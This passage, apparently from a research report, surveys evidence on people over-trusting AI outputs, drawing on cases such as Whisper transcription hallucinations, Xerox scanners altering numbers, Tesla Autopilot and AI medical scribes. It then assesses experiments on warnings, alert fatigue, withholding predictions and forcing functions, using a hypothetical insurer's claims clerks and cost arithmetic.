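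Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 problem recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable made-up text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems might have failed on different recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other speech systems on files of pure noise and found that they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files.

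Training a transcription system to write nothing when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper that its developers had trained on non-speech audio wrote words on only 16.7% of Zolkepli's near-silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that people had actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training the model on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

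Whisper's original program includes a setting that suppresses text when speech seems unlikely. Zolkepli says that vLLM, a program for running models at large scale, doesn't offer that setting. A company that tested Whisper in one program and used it in the other would be relying on test results for a different system.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) maintains that reviewers can recognise and filter out most of the sentences that Whisper invents within speech. Some inventions are obvious, such as a subtitle credit at the end of a private conversation, but others fit the context. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations. In one, a person was describing their mother's death, and Whisper added, "My wife, whom I loved so much." Koenecke and colleagues contrast this kind of error with an ordinary mishearing. Someone who reads "orchestra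 violence" can work out that the speaker meant violins, but a false quotation gives the reader no such clue.

Hospitals used Whisper even though OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains", so medical visits were outside the scope OpenAI claimed for it. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had access to a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, and that the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and said it was working to reduce the amount of text the model made up.

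Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but its tool erased the recording. A clinician who had just seen the patient could still check the note from memory, somewhat as the call screeners could draw on the call, while a doctor who opened the note a year later could not. Burke and Schellmann give an example from the earlier research in which Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", but they don't identify any patient whose treatment changed because of an invented passage. Neither they nor Koenecke and colleagues tested reviewers, so neither source documents the third condition.

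### Scans with altered numbers

In 2013, David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine and found that the scan showed different floor areas for some rooms. He had switched off text recognition, according to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013), so the errors did not come from misread characters. HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* quotes his finding that the machine was replacing small patches of the image "in a very subtle and dangerous way".

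Xerox said the problem would not occur on factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it on those settings, as Slashdot reported in *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*.

Building plans are ordinary documents to scan, so the scanner failed on an input it should have supported. Any software that later read the scan would receive a corrupted input. Suppose a scanner changed £4,180 to £4,780 on a repair firm's invoice. The claims system would accurately copy the wrong amount from the scan, and a careful clerk who compared the form with the scan would find that they matched. Only the paper original would reveal the error. None of these accounts identifies anyone who ordered materials or paid a bill because of a wrong digit, though someone probably has.

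### Cars that still needed a driver

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal accident involving Autopilot in the United States, which happened in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, and the car hit the trailer.

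The evidence that a person relied on the system is much better in this case than in the cases involving documents, but the evidence that the input was out of scope is weaker. A validated scope includes the user and the setting, and a driver watching a film was clearly outside the intended use. However, the trailer may have been the kind of object that Autopilot was supposed to recognise but missed. The output was also not entirely normal, because the car had given repeated alerts, though these concerned the driver's hands and did not indicate that the system had failed to detect something ahead.

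The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role, and concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more alerts and controls. A few months later, the agency opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

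A driver has far less time than the clerk but can see the contrary evidence directly, so the comparison between them is loose, as it was with Skitka's flight simulation.

### Notes by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were recordings or written scenarios, so no real patients were at risk. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

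Some of the scribes' errors closely resemble the insurer's problems. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied, much as the claims system treated a crossed-out clause as still in force. In another consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

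Two scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In one of these, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations but give no rate, because they had no reliable record of how many of the 142 consultations were remote.

The inaudible answer was a corrupted input, and nothing in the note indicated this. But a supplier may well sell its scribe for telephone calls, so a call is not necessarily an unsupported input. No clinician signed the notes as part of their work, so the census can't show how many errors a busy doctor would have caught. The scribes also had no access to patient records, and such access might have prevented some errors, such as invented names.

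Two clinicians checked samples of the reported errors. One agreed with 20 out of 21 and the other with all 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever the system had flagged. If so, the clinicians checking the census were also giving too much weight to an automated output.

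The error rate also depended heavily on the AI reviewers' instructions. The strict procedure found errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When the researchers told a model to count as an error anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5% of the same notes.

### Chatbot users who didn't complain

Chat transcripts show how users respond to an answer only if they write something. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that something had gone wrong in about 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were clearly visible from the conversation, and the rest were mixed. A company that learned of failures only through complaints would have missed most of them.

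Users who said nothing didn't necessarily believe the answer. Most of the conversations were a single question and answer, and someone who spotted a mistake may have closed the window. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. Some of these users noticed the problem and gave up, while others presumably left with wrong information, but the transcripts don't show what they did next. The researchers also didn't record whether the questions were outside the model's scope.

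Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can spot mistakes and are inclined to object to them. Incorrect code also tends to fail visibly, whereas an incorrect entry on a form, such as "Burst pipes: covered", can go unnoticed for years.

To see whether newer models had the same problem, the researchers had four of them answer 2,000 of the original questions. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the failures were still "invisible". The share of invisible failures is weak evidence about people, because no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained.

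### Why incident records cannot give a rate

An insurer might want to know what share of wrong forms its clerks approve when a document is out of scope. To calculate this, it would need the number of wrong forms they approved and the number they reviewed. Incident reports give only part of the first number and none of the second. The number of reports depends on five quantities:

reports = out-of-scope inputs × share with a wrong output × share accepted × share discovered × share reported

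Two offices can file the same number of reports even if clerks in one approve wrong forms far more often. Suppose each office receives 18 wrong forms based on out-of-scope documents. In the first, clerks approve 15 (83%), and a fifth of those mistakes are discovered and reported. In the second, clerks approve six (33%), and half are discovered and reported. Both offices file three reports. If the first office improved its audits, it could file more reports even if its clerks had become more careful.

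Incident records also tend to leave out successes and near misses. If a clerk sees the red ink and corrects the form, nobody is likely to report an incident. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted that he had driven past exits on Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He came to no harm, so he would not appear in any count of crashes. The regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes, 13 of them fatal, but we can't use those 13 to estimate how often drivers misuse Autopilot, because the records leave out journeys that ended safely.

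An error can come to light because one person persists. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes giving Xerox plenty of time before he published his findings. Organisations may have good reasons to keep quiet, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like Allegheny County's are fairly common but that organisations do not commonly disclose them.

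Even when researchers count errors systematically, the unit matters. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in 1.4% of recordings. Burke and Schellmann mention a researcher who found it in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. These figures look contradictory, but the first concerns clips that lasted about ten seconds. A 20-minute meeting contains 120 such clips. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in the whole transcript would be

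1 − 0.986^120 ≈ 0.82

or about eight in ten. The two sets of recordings differed in other ways, so the close match is partly luck.

The choice of material can matter even more. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for clips on which Whisper had obviously failed. These made up 54.7% of a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, but only 0.01% of a collection of carefully prepared speech. An insurer that tested its claims system only on clean, typed policies could get a similarly reassuring result.

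De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare how screeners treated right and wrong scores because the county had recorded every decision and the score shown on screen at the time, including the many cases nobody complained about. Most organisations that use AI to fill in forms could store the same information, but they would also need a way to find out afterwards what the output should have been.

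## Experiments on warnings about the input

A scope warning could help a clerk who already has the struck-out policy on the screen, and for whom records of past errors come too late. It might be a line above the form saying that the policy contains handwritten changes and that the system reads only printed text. In the experiment with New York flats, people who could see the whole pricing formula were no longer at a disadvantage when they got a note of this kind. More direct studies of such warnings had mixed results. Participants in one set of experiments made much better use of an AI's predictions when a message pointed out the unusual cases, but most of a small group of radiologists didn't want such a message.

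### The same correction for every case

*Warnings and Endorsements* (2025), by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo of Harvard Business School and three colleagues, reports three experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help. Some cases resembled the AI's training data, and others, called outliers, did not. An AI's predictions may be further off for outliers, so people should correct them by more.

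Suppose an AI overestimates repair costs by £100 on ordinary jobs and £1,000 on unusual ones. Someone who subtracts £400 from every estimate will be £300 too low on the ordinary jobs and £600 too high on the unusual ones. The researchers expected people to behave roughly like this, correcting the two kinds of estimate by amounts that were too similar. They measured how far each person's final answer was from the best possible prediction. Using the true outcome would have added noise, because chance makes even the best prediction miss sometimes.

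In the first experiment, conducted online, participants who faced a mixture of usual and unusual cases deviated from the best prediction by 143% to 176% more than participants who faced only one kind. They had trouble changing the size of their correction from one case to the next, not making large corrections, since participants who saw only unusual cases did much better. A clerk who approves every form is an extreme example of this problem, because the clerk's correction is always zero.

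In *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan describes similar behaviour in experiments she ran with two of the same colleagues. People sometimes have information that the AI lacks, as when a shop manager has seen a fashion becoming popular on social media. Unless the researchers prompted them, participants gave the AI's prediction a constant weight, whether or not their own knowledge was valuable in that case. This raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Telling people which variables the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%. Encouraging them to start from the AI's prediction and adjust it only for what they alone knew reduced errors by a further 21%.

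The insurer could do something similar with a permanent note that the claims system reads printed words and ignores pen marks and colour. A clerk who had read the note would know what the red ink meant, but would still have to open the policy to find it.

### Marking the unusual cases and the usual ones

In the second experiment, the researchers tested two messages about the case on the screen: a warning that its feature values made it an outlier, and an endorsement stating that the values were within the usual range. The warning reduced participants' deviation from the best prediction by an average of 35%, the endorsement reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%.

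These are large effects for a line of text, but about half of the deviation remains. If participants in the second experiment started out as far from the best prediction as those in the first, both messages together would still leave them 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case.

Adding endorsements to warnings cut the remaining deviation by about a fifth. This is a little surprising, because if every unusual case carries a warning, a case without one must be usual, and an endorsement adds no information. Participants may not have drawn a conclusion from the absence of a warning, or they may not have assumed that the warnings were complete.

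A warning is either present or absent, but an AI's accuracy may decline gradually as cases become more unusual. Someone who makes a large correction whenever a warning appears could therefore overcorrect a case that is only slightly unusual. The third experiment included such cases, which the researchers call "fringeliers" because their features fell just outside the range of the training data. Warnings and endorsements still worked with these cases included. In a claims office, a borderline case might be a policy on which somebody has ticked a clause in pencil without changing it.

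The insurer can't assume that its clerks would improve by as much. A program can tell with certainty whether a number lies outside a known range, but software that looks for crossed-out clauses could confuse a pen stroke with a crease in the paper. On the other hand, the clerks can find the right answer in the policy instead of guessing how large a correction to make, so a warning that leads a clerk to open the file could remove the error completely.

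### Warnings about AI in general

An insurer with no detector could still remind clerks that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such reminders in a medical task. Participants decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. A simulated AI advised them on the first 60 images and made systematic errors, raising false alarms for some participants and missing cases of the disease for others. Everyone then classified another 25 images without the AI.

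In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The group that learned the error rate followed wrong advice less often and was less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when later working alone. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general message about possible errors and biases in AI also made people less likely to repeat its mistakes when working alone.

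The third experiment added a group that received the message but had no AI. The message gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it. The warning therefore did not fully cancel the effect of bad advice on a task that people could manage alone. Because Vicente and Matute had designed the AI to be misleading, this result doesn't mean that people would do better without a useful system.

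Inherited mistakes would matter in a claims office too. A new clerk who sees the system count crossed-out clauses on hundreds of forms might conclude that this is the firm's policy and keep applying it when the system is down. A general reminder on the login page wouldn't help the clerk identify which forms to doubt.

### Doctors who saw alerts on unusual X-rays

Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, had four radiologists and four other physicians look for pneumonia in 26 chest X-rays with a mock-up of an AI assistant. Some of the X-rays appeared to show children, and a model trained on adults may misread such images. On half of these, the assistant showed a red box and a short phrase warning that the image was unlike its training data. Other alerts marked very high or very low confidence, and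 heat-map explanations that highlighted something outside the lungs.

All four non-radiologists wanted the input alert in a future system, but only one radiologist did. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so benefit more from knowing when it is unreliable. If that is right, a clerk who depends on the system to read long policies might welcome a scope warning more than a specialist who reads every policy anyway.

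Four of the eight doctors said the alert led them to disregard the AI. But each doctor saw the alert on two X-rays, and the AI was right about one of them, so disregarding it both times would have meant rejecting good advice along with the bad. A clerk is in a better position, because after a warning the clerk can check the policy itself instead of guessing unaided.

The complaints were partly about wording. One participant had to read the alert several times to understand it, and another said that an AI making excuses for itself was "more of a nuisance than anything". A third thought the confidence figure already gave all the necessary information, but it might not on the struck-out policy. The three people who knew most about AI were the most positive about the alert. The researchers tried a longer version with examples of typical training images, but participants generally found it unhelpful.

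People can also take a warning as a sign that the AI is working well. One participant thought at first that the alert about odd heat maps implied an exceptional case in which the AI had reached "some brilliant conclusion". Another trusted the AI more after the alert, because the system had at least detected that its heat map was in the wrong place. A message such as "unusual document" might similarly leave a clerk unsure whether the form needs checking. "The system can't read the handwriting on page 3" would be harder to misunderstand.

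Radensky and colleagues did not test whether the input alert made doctors more accurate. They used this first study to collect reactions, with hand-picked X-rays and far more unusual cases than a hospital would see. The radiologists disliked the alert, which matters because people may ignore messages they dislike. But opinions don't reliably predict effects, since radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiment had a low opinion of advice labeled as AI and still followed it.

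### Confidence alerts and accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy in a second study, with 33 radiologists, but only for the confidence alerts. They chose these because the first group of radiologists had liked them best and the other alerts needed more design work. Each participant rated how suspicious an X-ray looked on a seven-point scale, saw the AI's suggestion and rated the X-ray again. The AI flagged unusually high or low confidence on one set of nine X-rays and gave no alerts on another nine.

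The alerts made no detectable difference to how far people moved towards the right answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants also weren't significantly keener to use the version with alerts.

This is weak evidence against input alerts. Both versions showed the AI's confidence on the screen, so an alert only drew attention to a figure, such as 51% or 99%, that was already easy to recognize as unusual. An alert about an unusual input provides information that may not otherwise be on the screen.

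The X-rays were also rather easy. The researchers kept only images on which several expert radiologists agreed. On the images with extreme confidence, participants were right seven times out of eight before they saw the AI's suggestion. With 33 people and eight such images each, that makes about 33 wrong first answers, and alerts could help correct only the half given in the version with alerts. An alert could also stop someone from abandoning a right answer, but people seldom need that on easy images. The researchers mention another possibility, that the alerts in this study were smaller and easier to overlook than those in the first.

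### What an imperfect warning is worth

An insurer has to consider a detector's mistakes as well as the clerks' reactions. Suppose that its detector flags 90% of out-of-scope documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Under the invented figures used earlier, a check costs 1, a missed error costs 20, and the system makes an error on 60% of out-of-scope documents and 2% of supported ones. If clerks check every flagged form and no others, a thousand documents cost the following:

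| Document | Number | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope, flagged | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Out of scope, not flagged | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Supported, flagged | 48.5 | 48.5 | 0 |
| Supported, not flagged | 921.5 | 0 | 368.6 |

The total is about 480, compared with 748 for accepting everything and 418 for perfect knowledge of which documents are out of scope. The detector achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction. Most of what remains comes from ordinary mistakes on supported documents, which a scope warning isn't meant to catch.

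False flags do surprisingly little damage in this calculation. A true flag saves 11, because it prevents an expected loss of 12 for a check that costs 1. A false flag wastes only 0.60, because the check occasionally finds an ordinary mistake. One true flag therefore pays for about 18 false ones. The total for any detector is

total cost = 748 − c × (330d − 582f)

where d is the share of out-of-scope documents that the detector flags, f is the share of supported documents that it wrongly flags and c is the share of flagged forms that clerks check. With d at 0.90 and c at 1, the detector is worth having until it wrongly flags just over half of all supported documents.

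But c is unlikely to stay at 1 when most flags are false.

| Supported documents wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are true | Total cost if clerks check every flag | Total cost if clerks check half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 480 | 614 |
| 20% | 12% | 567 | 658 |
| 40% | 7% | 684 | 716 |

Raising false flags from 5% to 20% adds 87 to the cost if clerks still check them all, and 178 if the extra flags also lead clerks to ignore half of them.

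Clerks can also open every flagged file but read it carelessly. If they spend the full five minutes on each but catch only half the errors, the total is about 652. That is worse than ignoring half the flags at random and checking the rest properly, because the insurer still pays for every check. A warning that doesn't say what to look for could easily have this result.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many, especially repeated or false ones. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI that marks suspected brain bleeds. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. About a third agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits,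 and 30.8% agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions.

Two of the 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while about half trusted it when it agreed. An alert is most useful when it flags something people hadn't noticed, but the radiologists reported the least trust in that situation. In their comments, many blamed false alerts on calcium deposits or streaks in the image, and one asked the organisation to remove the AI.

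These answers record opinions, so they can't show how many correct alerts the radiologists dismissed. The alerts were also about bleeding and not about unsupported scans. But the arithmetic that Del Gaizo and colleagues use to explain the complaints applies to any detector of something rare. They call it an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that performs well on paper seems inaccurate to its users because most of its alerts are false. If s is the share of documents that are out of scope, then

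share of flags that are true = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

When 3% of documents are out of scope, 36% of the warnings from the insurer's detector are correct. That share falls to 15% if only 1% of documents are out of scope, and to 5% if 0.3% are. A successful campaign to stop brokers from amending policies by hand would therefore make the warnings less believable, even with the same detector.

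Even when a flag correctly marks a document as out of scope, checking it often turns up no error, because the system gets 40% of such documents right. At the original rates, 77% of all flagged forms are correct, so a clerk has better than a one-in-four chance of checking five in a row without finding an error. Each flagged form is still well worth checking for the insurer, since the expected loss on it is about 4.5 and a check costs 1, but a clerk who keeps finding no errors may conclude otherwise.

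Skipping checks also teaches clerks that skipping is safe. If they hear about only a quarter of the errors they let through, about 94% of skipped flags will have no visible consequence except five minutes saved. *Warning* (2026), a paper on why useful warnings can backfire, identifies this kind of situation as dangerous because people who decide from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes, and the behaviour that a warning discourages, such as texting while driving, is usually rewarding. The paper adds that a warning can draw attention to the behaviour it advises against. In a claims office, the message "Do not approve without opening the file" might remind a busy clerk that approving without opening the file is possible.

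An insurer could respond by making the detector more selective. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 70% of out-of-scope documents but wrongly flags just 1% of the others. If clerks checked every flag, this setting would cost about 523, compared with 480 for the original. But about two-thirds of its flags would be correct, so clerks might check more of them. If they checked nine in ten of these flags but only half of the original ones, the stricter setting would cost about 545 and the original 614. The best setting therefore depends on how many flags clerks check under each, which the insurer can learn only by observing them.

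The insurer also has to decide whether to show clerks a flag or the detector's full score. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong compared a continuous AI risk score with a coarser signal, cut at a threshold derived from theory. Decisions were significantly better with the coarse signal than with either the full score or the loan application alone. The specialists differed considerably in how they made decisions, and adapting the signal to each person's past decisions could improve results further. The score measured loan risk, not a detector's uncertainty about a document, so the experiment supports simple flags only indirectly.

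### When no flag appears

When a system flags some documents, clerks may take a missing flag as a sign that a document is safe. In the insurer's example, this is mostly reasonable. Only three of the 924 or so unflagged documents are out of scope, and the average expected loss on an unflagged form is about 0.44, which is too low to justify a check. But if the struck-out policy is one of the three, its form still has a 60% chance of being wrong.

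Four of the 65 radiologists surveyed (6.2%) agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly than usual after the AI had labelled it negative. The true share may well be higher, because people don't always notice when they are less careful and may not want to admit it. None of the four specialised in the brain, but the numbers are too small to show that specialists are immune. About a third of all respondents also felt that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, and this confidence is dangerous when the tool misses one.

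A poor detector could be worse than none if it falsely reassures clerks. Suppose that before the insurer installed a detector, clerks noticed 30% of the errors on out-of-scope documents without special effort, perhaps because they had spoken to the broker or spotted some red ink. That would have reduced the cost of accepting everything from 748 to 640. Suppose also that clerks stop noticing these errors once they have flags to rely on. The 90% detector still reduces the cost to 480. But a detector that has the same rate of false flags and catches fewer than about 42% of out-of-scope documents leaves the insurer worse off than before.

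Endorsements make this problem worse. They helped participants in *Warnings and Endorsements* because they correctly identified the usual cases. If the insurer printed "Supported document" on every unflagged form, the three misses would carry that label too, which would discourage the clerk from checking the forms the detector got wrong. An insurer could limit the label to what the software has established, such as "No handwriting found", which leaves open whether the document is an invoice or an estimate.

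The misses may also be concentrated in one kind of document. A detector that looks for pen marks could flag every amended policy but miss every estimate. If a repair firm noticed that its estimates went straight through and others copied it, a batch might contain 30 extra estimates, all of which would reach the clerk without a flag. At the same error rate, they would add about 360 to the insurer's expected losses, which is more than the detector saves.

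## Experiments on other interface features and training

When the detector misses a document outside the system's scope, the clerk sees the estimate with no warning. The insurer could also change what clerks see and do with every form, or teach them where the system fails, and some of these measures might help with documents the detector misses. Most experiments on these measures used ordinary inputs on which an AI was unsure or wrong. They show whether a measure helps people resist a bad answer, but its effect on the struck-out policy can only be inferred.

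### Withholding the output

With a scope warning, the clerk still sees a completed form. The system could instead leave the form blank and pass the document to the clerk, a method called selective prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this method in which 198 people recruited online judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers used 80 photographs that an AI had been too unsure to decide about, chosen so that its best guess was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four ways.

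| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56% |
| Both the message and the guess | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, although it contained no information about the photograph. The researchers believe that participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not record how long participants looked at the photographs.

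Showing the AI's guess did harm. When a wrong guess appeared without the message, accuracy was 41.9%, compared with an average of 50.6% for the same photographs in the other conditions. Correct guesses helped less than wrong ones hurt, because participants already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right. An insurer that passes a form to a clerk therefore has reason to be cautious about leaving the system's guess on it in grey. The clerk's job is otherwise easier than the participants' task, because a person can usually see a pen stroke that software misses.

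A system that fills in a form may be unsure of only one field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied the effect of withholding only some of an AI's predictions. In their study, 259 clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients unaided, then six with an AI. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions that the AI got wrong or for which the researchers would have withheld the prediction.

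| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided rate, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did with the wrong predictions. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise in missed treatments from 31%. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. However, everyone in that group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

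A clerk could misread a blank in the same way. If the system filled in the policyholder's name, the dates and the limit but left "special conditions" empty, the clerk might conclude that the policy has none and miss the boiler requirement. This mistake would be less likely if the field contained a note, such as "Handwriting on page 3 not read", than if the insurer left it empty and explained once during training what a blank means.

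Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool accounted for most of the increase in missed treatments. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points from the unaided cases, compared with 2 points for those who had used one. But the group with experience of these tools was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

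Jabbour and colleagues could withhold the wrong predictions because they knew the right diagnoses. In a claims office, a detector would have to decide which predictions to withhold. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) describe a system closer to the insurer's needs, which identifies inputs unlike its training data and sends them to people. They tested it on recorded and partly simulated decisions, which assumes that people decide a case the same way whether or not they know that an AI has passed it to them. The results with clinicians cast doubt on that assumption.

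Withholding advice may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group knew the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to be useful, and it withheld advice from them on two decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Participants who rated their own financial skill highly followed that advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised. The other participants followed it less after abstentions (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

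All of the advice was good, so the self-rated experts gained by following it more often. The same effect could do harm in a claims office, where experienced clerks who see the system decline marked-up policies might more readily accept the forms it does fill in, including the one for an estimate that the detector missed. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. On the two decisions where one group received no advice, the AI told the other group to choose a particular good option even if they had already picked an equally good one. That advice may have annoyed some of the self-rated experts in that group and made them less receptive.

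The main advantage of withholding over a warning is that the clerk can't simply approve an empty form. Suppose filling in a form by hand costs 2, twice as much as checking one, and the insurer uses the detector that flags 90% of out-of-scope documents and 5% of the others. Withholding then has a total cost of about 556 per thousand documents, compared with 480 for a warning if clerks check every flagged form and 614 if they check half. But these figures assume that clerks fill in forms without mistakes. If they get more than about 4% wrong, withholding costs more than the warning they ignore half the time.

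### Asking for a judgement first

The insurer could make the clerk record whether burst pipes are covered before the completed form appears. Researchers call features like this cognitive forcing functions, because people have to think about the task to continue. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them: deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation, waiting for the recommendation, and choosing whether to see it. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these features reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that participants gave the lowest ratings to the features that reduced it most.

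Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot design, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing features failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested a task that resembles the clerk's. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions on topics such as maternity leave and travel expenses. For each question, participants had a reference document of about 550 words and a suggested answer from a language model. Four of the suggestions were plausible but unsupported by the document. One group had to write an answer before seeing the suggestion, a second had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task, and a third saw highlighting in the document. Each participant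 had their group's feature for half of the questions.

The researchers rated the final answers with six yes-or-no questions. The average score was 5.77 when the suggestion was right and 4.34 when it was wrong, and none of the three features significantly reduced this gap. Participants used wrong suggestions only 13% of the time, compared with 92% for right ones, so the features had little overreliance to reduce. Each group also had only about 11 people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit.

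Some participants abandoned or spoiled what they had written first. One drafted a reply telling the customer that they, the participant, did not have the information, then submitted a reworded version of the AI's wrong answer. Others kept the AI's wrong answer and added a correct one that contradicted it. One of them told an employee to use the corporate credit card for a private hotel booking and, in the next sentence, to use a personal card. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study also gave up some correct first estimates, so recording a judgement does not ensure that people stick to it. It can still make them look properly at what they are judging. In the experiment with New York flats, people who estimated each price before they heard about the formula were better at correcting its mistakes.

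The result may depend on what the reviewer has to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third group did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel more demanding, and doing both was no improvement. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so the insurer shouldn't choose between such features by asking clerks which they prefer.

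Asking clerks about the system's assumptions suits out-of-scope inputs well. For the struck-out policy, the question "Has anyone altered this policy by hand?" directs the clerk to the assumption that failed. To answer it, the clerk would need to open the file, and would probably see the pen stroke. But to write such questions, the insurer must already know which assumptions tend to fail, and clerks who answer "no" 200 times a day may stop looking.

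If a full judgement takes as long as a check, asking for one on every document costs 1,000 per thousand documents, compared with 748 for accepting everything. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend using forcing features only when the AI's confidence is low. That would save time, but it might skip the documents that concern the insurer, because a system can read the words of a crossed-out clause with high confidence.

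### Showing the source beside each value

Clerks would check more often if checking were quicker. Many products that extract data from documents can display the passage a value came from, so the reviewer can quickly compare the two. Ashktorab and colleagues tested a version of this in which the software highlighted the sentences in the reference document whose meaning was most similar to the AI's answer.

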